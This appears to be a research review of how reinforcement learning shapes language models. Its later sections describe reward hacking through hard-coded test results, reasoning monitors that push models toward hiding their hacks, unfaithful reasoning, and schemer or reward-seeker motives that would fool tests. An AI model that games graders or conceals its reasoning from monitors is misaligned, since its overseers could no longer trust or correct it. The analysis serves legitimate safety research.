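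Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used partial credit to train a model on puzzles it could not solve. They adapted the puzzles from an old game about sorting robots and invented a programming language for the solutions, so pretraining text contained no solutions in that language. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, and GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward made no progress. The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. After about 100 steps this stopped helping, and almost no program passed every test, so they switched back to the right-or-wrong reward. Fewer than 1 per cent of programs passed for about another 450 steps, and then the rate climbed abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

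Rare successes could help explain the long wait. Each step used 768 rollouts, so even a pass rate of one in 10,000 would give the model a success to learn from about every 13 steps. The starting model's pass@128 of zero doesn't rule this out, because no success in 12,800 attempts is compatible with a pass rate as high as one in 4,000. The experiment still shows that reward alone, with no example solutions, can take a model from no observed success to near-perfect accuracy if the grader gives credit for progress.

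### Chaining known steps

A model can also gain new abilities by combining old ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual functions that transform strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on combinations of these functions then taught it to handle combinations it had not seen, including longer ones than any in training, whereas next-token training on the same data did not. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that rewarding the model for single functions alone did not teach it to combine them. Similarly, on *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both.

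The most detailed evidence comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters according to fixed rules, so they knew everything in its pretraining data and could check every step it wrote. The model had to reduce a string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed that limit, so the model had to combine rules in a single step. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can rewrite "bae" directly as "a" without writing "bc" first.

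The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. During GRPO training, it first got better at single rules, then began to merge them, and eventually reused the same merged steps across problems. The model trained with RFT improved faster at first and then stalled. RFT trained it to copy every step of a successful answer, including invalid ones, and most of its shortcuts broke the rules. GRPO also compared successes with failures on the same prompt, which discouraged steps that were common among the failures.

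The result also held for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. The researchers first used SFT to teach it single steps, then trained it with GRPO. They tested it on 40 circuits at each of four levels that were too long for single steps. With 16 attempts per problem, the GRPO model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them, while the starting model rarely solved any with 1,024 attempts. The GRPO model also correctly applied a type of shortcut that neither the SFT examples nor the GRPO problems had required, on seven of nine circuits.

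The length limit exaggerates these results. The SFT model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit, so it might have solved many of the others with a higher limit. Reward training gave the model a shorter procedure that it had not been shown, for problems whose individual steps it could already do.

Pretraining still determined whether this could happen. GRPO did not reliably produce the shortcuts when the rewriting network's pretraining data contained the shrinking steps mostly in isolation, even though the steps were as frequent overall as in a version that worked. The data needed to include examples with several of these steps in a row.

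### Why supervised training often comes first

When a problem is much too hard for a model, every rollout fails in nearly every group, and those groups give GRPO no training signal. Training on a small amount of supervised text can change this, because the text contains complete solutions that the model would otherwise have to find by chance.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, measured the effect with two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. SFT taught three small models both operations separately, until they performed each almost perfectly. Some copies also saw 100 or 300 examples of the operations in combination. All then had the same GRPO training on combinations. The table gives pass@1 on new combinations before and after GRPO, in per cent:

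| Combined examples in SFT | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| 300 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

The Qwen models could perform both operations, but GRPO didn't help them because they never produced a complete solution it could reward. Gemma did improve, but when Qu checked the training prompts, it had already solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each before GRPO. That could mean as few as six successes in 128,000 attempts, which was apparently enough for GRPO to begin improving the model.

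This may also explain why two earlier results seem to conflict. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that GRPO improved a model's ability to chain problems together only if SFT had included some short chains, whereas Yuan and colleagues reported that reward could teach new combinations of skills the model had learnt separately. Both can be right if Yuan's model occasionally produced a full solution by chance and Krishnamurthy's, without the short chains, did not.

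A very small amount of supervised training can prepare a model for reinforcement learning when it targets the right problems. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured which problems a model could solve in 256 attempts. They picked ten that it rarely solved and ten just out of reach, trained it on a teacher's solutions to these, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this three times. Across five models, average pass@256 on mathematics rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The method differed from ordinary GRPO in both the teacher's help and the choice of problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

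A model can also write the solutions that prepare it for reinforcement learning. RRV and colleagues improved the results of GRPO by first training on the models' own varied solutions. They also tested the models before GRPO. Training on one varied solution per question lowered average pass@1 from 11.1 to 9.3 per cent and barely changed pass@64, which went from 46.3 to 46.9. With 64 solutions per question, pass@1 was 11.5. STaR, which trains on the model's ordinary correct answers, raised pass@1 to 13.0. GRPO still gave better final results after the varied solutions, so the model with the highest pass@1 was not the best starting point.

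### What counts as new

The two sides agree that reward cannot reinforce an answer that never appears, and that the starting model has to supply the parts. They disagree partly about what "new" means. The merged rewriting steps of Abdulsalam and colleagues count as new if it is enough that the starting model practically never produced the whole, but not if a new ability must include something the model could not already do in pieces. More data would not settle which definition to use. Qu argues that the question of whether reward adds abilities has no answer until one specifies what the starting model can do.

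Researchers also disagree about how often reward training on ordinary problems extends what a model can solve. In mathematics, most of the evidence from open models with up to 32 billion weights suggests that reward selects among abilities the model already has. The clearest examples of reward adding abilities come from artificial tasks that pretraining had barely covered, where the designers made sure that the model could sometimes succeed, or at least partly succeed.

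A better test would compare GRPO with training on samples from a frozen copy of the starting model. A GRPO run with 768 rollouts per step produces about 460,000 rollouts in 600 steps. Researchers could sample the same number of attempts at the same problems from the frozen copy, grade them, and train a second copy on the results, with positive weights for correct answers and negative weights for wrong ones. If reward only selects, the second copy should match the GRPO model, because the starting model could already produce everything worth selecting. If the GRPO model solves problems that the second copy cannot solve even with thousands of attempts, the difference must come from sampling a model that changes during training, so that each improvement makes the next one possible.

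The task would have to be one where guessing has almost no chance of success and a program can check every step. The length limit should also be high enough for the starting model to finish using its slower methods, so that a shorter solution isn't mistaken for a new ability.

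## What each signal teaches when the text or the grader is flawed

Most of the experiments so far used correct solutions for SFT and a reliable checking program for reinforcement learning. But real datasets contain false statements, and real graders sometimes give high marks to bad answers. These flaws affect the two methods differently, because SFT trains a model to match the proportions in its text, while reinforcement learning moves it towards whatever gets the highest reward.

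Suppose 80 per cent of texts name Canberra as the capital of Australia and 20 per cent name Sydney. The model with the lowest supervised loss gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2, so one in five of its sampled answers is wrong. If a grader instead marks each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and gets a fifth of its marks wrong at random, Canberra averages a reward of 0.8 and Sydney 0.2, so a model that maximises the average reward always answers Canberra. But if the grader's answer key lists Sydney, the model learns to always answer Sydney, even if it started out right four times in five.

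Reward training therefore averages out random grading errors and amplifies consistent ones, while supervised training reproduces errors about as often as they occur in the text. Always picking the most probable token would hide the Sydney error in the supervised model, but not an error that most of the texts share.

### Errors copied from text

Supervised loss trains the model on false statements just as it does on true ones. The update is largest where the model has already learned the correct fact, because the model then gives the false word a low probability.

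Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, note that large training collections contain many factual errors and that models repeat them. Later training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Reward is well suited to correcting them because a grader can mark a popular answer wrong, whereas the loss on ordinary text favours answers that appear often.

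The harm from flawed text depends on more than the number of mistakes. Most of the answers in Hou and colleagues' large SFT sets were wrong, with no visible damage to the scores. Yet Ren and colleagues' models became more willing to carry out harmful instructions after training on correct mathematics solutions. In both cases the model learned habits from the text that checking the final answers would not reveal.

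### Facts the model does not know

A model trained on text with no errors can still learn to make false statements. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Their explanation compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Take a mixture in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the language model as a classifier. It counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements, then

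error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate on the left is how often the model's own statements are false. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the text contains them.

A birthday that the model has never seen has one valid date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. Half of the mixture is valid, so the misclassification rate is 0.5. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both 99.7 per cent when rounded.

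A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would predict the text badly. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the rate at which the supervised loss changes when one rescales the probabilities above the threshold. While δ is large, training can lower the loss by reducing δ, so minimizing the loss pushes the model towards calibrated guesses.

Researchers can estimate the share of such unknown facts from the pretraining text. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the text, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items that occur once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample has missed. The result applies to facts with no pattern behind them, and applies much less to spelling or arithmetic, where a model can learn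 a rule.

SFT can make this worse when the person who writes the answers knows more than the model. Suppose the writer looks up an obscure chemist's birthday and includes it in the training set. The model learns that date, but it also learns to answer questions of this form with a date, even for people it knows nothing about. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced false statements and later increased them.

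Adding "I don't know" to the training text helps only on questions the model can't answer, and the writer can't identify those from the questions alone. A developer could first sample several answers to each question from the model, then write "I don't know" for the questions it keeps getting wrong. The loss function would stay the same, but the text would now depend on what this particular model knows.

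### Grading that rewards guessing

The usual grading rule teaches a model to guess rather than abstain, even though reward might seem a natural way to teach abstention because a grader can observe the model's own successes and failures. The rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

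Now subtract k points for a wrong answer. The average reward for guessing becomes

p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make guessing pay only above a chosen confidence t, the designer solves t = k/(1 + k) for k:

k = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence at which guessing starts to pay | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 67% | 2 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

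Kalai and colleagues derive the same formula, but they state a penalty of 2 for 75 per cent confidence, where the formula gives 3.

The penalty changes the direction of the GRPO update. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts one is right, three are wrong and four are "I don't know".

| Rollout | Advantage with grades of 1 and 0 | Advantage with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 right | +2.65 | +1.26 |
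| 3 wrong | −0.38 each | −1.26 each |
| 4 "I don't know" | −0.38 each | +0.63 each |

Under the usual grades, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer. The four answers have a total advantage of +1.51, so training makes the model answer more often. With the penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, their total is −2.53 and the model learns to abstain, which is right for a model that is correct in only a quarter of its answers. To avoid negative rewards, a designer could give 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one. After GRPO's normalisation, these grades produce the same advantages as the penalty.

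A penalty for wrong answers can also stop a model from learning. With a pass rate of 5 per cent and a penalty of 3, answering earns −2.8 on average, so the model soon abstains every time. GRPO then has no differences in grade to learn from, and the model never finds the correct solutions it could have learned from. It may be safer to train the skill first and add the penalty later.

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks, because developers choose and tune models by their scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating the threshold t and the penalty in each question, so that one model can adapt to any threshold. Damani and colleagues address the same problem during training by rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately.

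The derivation shows which behaviour the grades favour, but not how much of the false confidence in current models comes from the grading. A base model already guesses because of the supervised loss, and right-or-wrong grading then removes a reason to stop guessing.

### Reward hacking

Some flaws, such as rewarding guesses, are visible in the grading rule, but people notice others only when a model finds them. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward in a way the designers did not want, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results instead of computing them.

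Suppose a model's honest programs pass the tests 30 per cent of the time, and one program in 1,000 hard-codes the results and always passes. A supervised dataset with the same proportion of hard-coded programs would teach the model to hard-code about one time in 1,000. In reinforcement learning, the average push towards a choice is its probability times its advantage, which here is 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007. This push is weak, but a run with 460,000 rollouts would produce about 460 hard-coded programs even if the rate stayed at its starting level, and the push grows with every success. Once half of the programs are hard-coded, it is 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175, or 250 times as strong.

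The more often honest programs fail, the more reward a model can gain by cheating. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and honest programs pass 95 per cent of the time, a program that hard-codes the expected outputs earns at most 0.05 more than the honest average. Very hard tasks, and tasks with broken tests that no honest program can pass, therefore reinforce cheating the most.

An AI judge may overrate a persuasive explanation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a security simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of another OpenAI model's actions. It missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation, and 51 per cent when it also received the other model's full written reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many records the comparison covered or why the judge did worse. If a judge like this supplied the reward, training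 would favour whatever wording misled it.

Cheating has become rare in some of the newest models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a 25-scenario benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. Several models from other companies cheated in more than 10 per cent. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Google's Carbon model tried to cheat in 0.4 per cent of cases on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and never succeeded.

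Gray Swan points out that agents encounter opportunities to cheat many times a day. A model that cheats at 0.8 per cent of opportunities would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent ones. The company also argues that a model that cheats when little is at stake is likely to cause larger problems elsewhere. The rates do not test that claim, since they measure only how often models cheat.

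### A penalty on written reasoning

An obvious response to reward hacking is to read the model's reasoning and penalise any plan to cheat. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for that model, estimates the effect of training on written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results, which come from an existing small run that was not part of any production model.

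Over the run, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, hacking language stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

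If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent as the suspicious features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The unmentioned ones would have risen from 11 to 46, and the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61 per cent drop would then come from the model using fewer words about each hack, rather than openly discussing fewer hacks. But a suspicious feature is not always a hack, so the true total is uncertain.

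An example shows why a penalty on the reasoning can have this effect. Suppose a model takes a shortcut openly in 40 per cent of its rollouts, takes one silently in 5 per cent and works honestly in the other 55. Shortcuts always pass the tests and honest work passes 40 per cent of the time. The penalty is 1 point.

| Rollout | Reward if the penalty is for mentioning a shortcut | Push | Reward if the penalty is for taking one | Push |
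|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open shortcut | 0 | −0.108 | 0 | −0.088 |
| Silent shortcut | 1 | +0.037 | 0 | −0.011 |
| Honest work | 0.4 | +0.072 | 0.4 | +0.099 |

When mentions of a shortcut in the reasoning are penalized, honest work gains the most at first, so the penalty may seem to be working. But shortcuts that go unmentioned earn the highest reward, and with enough training they replace honest work. Penalizing the shortcut itself removes that advantage, provided the grader can detect a shortcut from the solution alone. This is difficult, which is why developers are tempted to use the reasoning.

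Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*). Mowshowitz adds that indirect pressure can still make monitoring harder. Training that grades only final answers also changes the weights that produce the reasoning.

Reasoning can also be incomplete without any such penalty. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When the researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often invented a justification for the wrong answer and left out the hint.

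### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not generally make models want a high reward, although a model that hacks its grader looks as though it does. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

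In a policy gradient, the reward multiplies the gradient, and the model need not represent the reward at all. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins as it does this, so the update strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because pressing it was never reinforced.

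Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward, in response to the common claim that it selects for models that get a lot of reward. If a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. Evolution likewise selected for the number of surviving descendants, but people mostly want other things. Turner adds that an agent that cares about clean rooms would avoid pressing a button that gives it reward, because pressing it would train the agent to care about the button instead.

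Turner thinks the theorems that guarantee the best possible reward do not support the reply, because they assume that the agent tries every option. A robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Language models do not try every option either, as the exploration results in the previous section showed.

Turner's argument is about a model's goals, so it allows for models that exploit flawed graders. A model can hard-code test results because doing so earned reward in training, without representing the reward or having it as a goal. Frequent reward hacking is therefore weak evidence against the argument. Stronger evidence would be a model tampering with the reward itself, by a method it had never used in training, and doing worse at its task as a result.

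Pretraining is a more serious difficulty. The robot has no thoughts about reward for the first updates to strengthen, but a language model has already been trained on text about graders, test suites and reinforcement learning. Some of its early rollouts may include reasoning such as "the tests probably check only these cases". If that reasoning leads to a higher grade, the mechanism Turner describes will strengthen it. Turner acknowledges that starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way the essay does not analyse, and that training on many kinds of task might reinforce thoughts about reward in all of them.

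### Several motives that fit the same rewards

The behavioral selection model treats training as selection among motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motive that would produce nearly the same well-rewarded behaviour in training.

Fitness-seekers, the first family, aim to be selected by training, or to achieve something that closely leads to selection, such as a high reward. Schemers, the second, want something else in the long run and seek a high reward only because it keeps them in use until they can get it. The third family is a kludge, a collection of narrower aims that happen to earn rewards on the training tasks, such as pleasing the user and making tests pass.

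Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges all earn about the same reward, so which one emerges depends on which motives the network learns most easily. Redwood Research suggests that fitness-seekers and schemers have an advantage over kludges because a single aim covers every task. But schemers also have to reason from a distant goal to the immediate reward. Training never requires this to be a separate step, so it may fade or never develop. These are arguments about plausibility, and Redwood Research says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

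Fitness-seekers also differ among themselves. One might aim for reward on the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a grade. Another might aim for the return on a single action, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. When a language model gets one grade at the end of its answer and γ is 1, the return is the same for every token, so the two aims lead to identical behaviour. If different steps receive different rewards, the behaviour differs. A third kind, the influence-seeker, aims to keep shaping what the model does after training, and would give up reward to do so.

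On this account, Turner is right that selection favours everything that accompanies reward, but reward-seeking remains a possible motive. To support the claim that reward will not be the main motive, Turner also needs a reason to think that narrower aims are easier to learn or are learned first.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

Some of the dispute concerns speed, and a small calculation can make it precise. Let s be the share of rollouts in which the model reasons explicitly about what the grader wants, and let Δ be the extra reward those rollouts earn. If a single raw score x determines s, the policy gradient pushes x by s(1 − s)Δ. A change in x changes s by a further factor of s(1 − s), so the growth of s is proportional to

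s²(1 − s)²Δ

A rare habit grows very slowly. At the same Δ, a habit with a frequency of 1 per cent grows about 640 times more slowly than one with a frequency of 50 per cent.

Meanwhile the model gets better at the task by ordinary means, and Δ shrinks. Suppose Δ averages 0.2 over the 1,000 steps before it reaches zero, with a learning rate of 0.1. Suppose also that each step covers several kinds of task, that reasoning about the grader carries over fully from one kind to another, and that ordinary skill does not carry over at all. Each added kind of task then adds to the push on x, while the time before Δ disappears stays the same. Starting from s = 1 per cent, the results are:

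| Kinds of task | Share of rollouts with reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 6 | 89% |
| 10 | 99% |

The outcome changes sharply between five and six kinds of task. With five or fewer, ordinary skill catches up before the habit spreads, as Turner's argument would suggest, but with six or more the habit takes over, even though it began in only one rollout in 100. A rarer habit would need more kinds of task to take over, about 50 if it began in one rollout in 1,000.

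The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If ordinary skills also transfer, as some did in the experiments on mathematics and science, Δ shrinks sooner and the threshold rises. If reasoning about the grader earns no extra reward, it never spreads. The equation also applies to any other habit that helps on many tasks, such as checking one's work or reading the instructions carefully. It therefore shows how a general habit can beat many local ones, but it gives reward-seeking no advantage over other general habits. A schemer would also reason about the grader, so the calculation applies to scheming as well.

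### Evidence that could separate the motives

The motives should lead to different behaviour when reward is no longer tied to the task in the usual way. The following tests assume that the model understands the situation and believes what it is told.

| Situation | Kludge | Seeker of reward on the episode | Influence-seeker or schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar shortcut no longer earns a reward | Often keeps using it | Drops it | Drops it if using it could lead to retraining |
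| An unfamiliar method raises the reward without doing the task | Mostly ignores it | Uses it | Uses it only if the developers would not react |
| A high reward now would lead the developers to replace the model | No consistent choice | Takes the reward | Gives up the reward |

The second and third rows resemble what Redwood Research calls honest tests. Developers give a model real control over its own weights and training inside an isolated system, truthfully tell it so, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about the current reward should do so, even if it expects the developers to withdraw it afterwards. The weakness of these tests is that the model may suspect the developers will interrupt it and train it not to do this again, and it has little way of checking.

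Another method is to keep one good grader out of training. If a model scores well with the training grader and badly with the reserved one, it has learned to exploit the training grader. A kludge, a reward-seeker and a schemer could all produce this gap, so the gap alone doesn't distinguish them.

A model's written reasoning can leave its motives unclear. Mowshowitz quotes Argon's reasoning about whether to hijack a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program: "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model decided against it. The quoted sentence is consistent with avoiding deception, avoiding detection, or repeating a pattern from the many texts about deceptive AI. The low rates of cheating in the newest models are also ambiguous, since a model that seeks reward would stop cheating too once its graders reliably penalised cheating.

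Developers can also lose the evidence a test provides by training on it. A model that has learned to pass honest tests may only have learned not to believe them. Redwood Research warns that removing the reward-seekers that a test catches could leave influence-seekers or schemers, which have a reason to pass. The most informative tests are therefore those that developers never use for training or for choosing between models, though commercial pressure makes both uses tempting.
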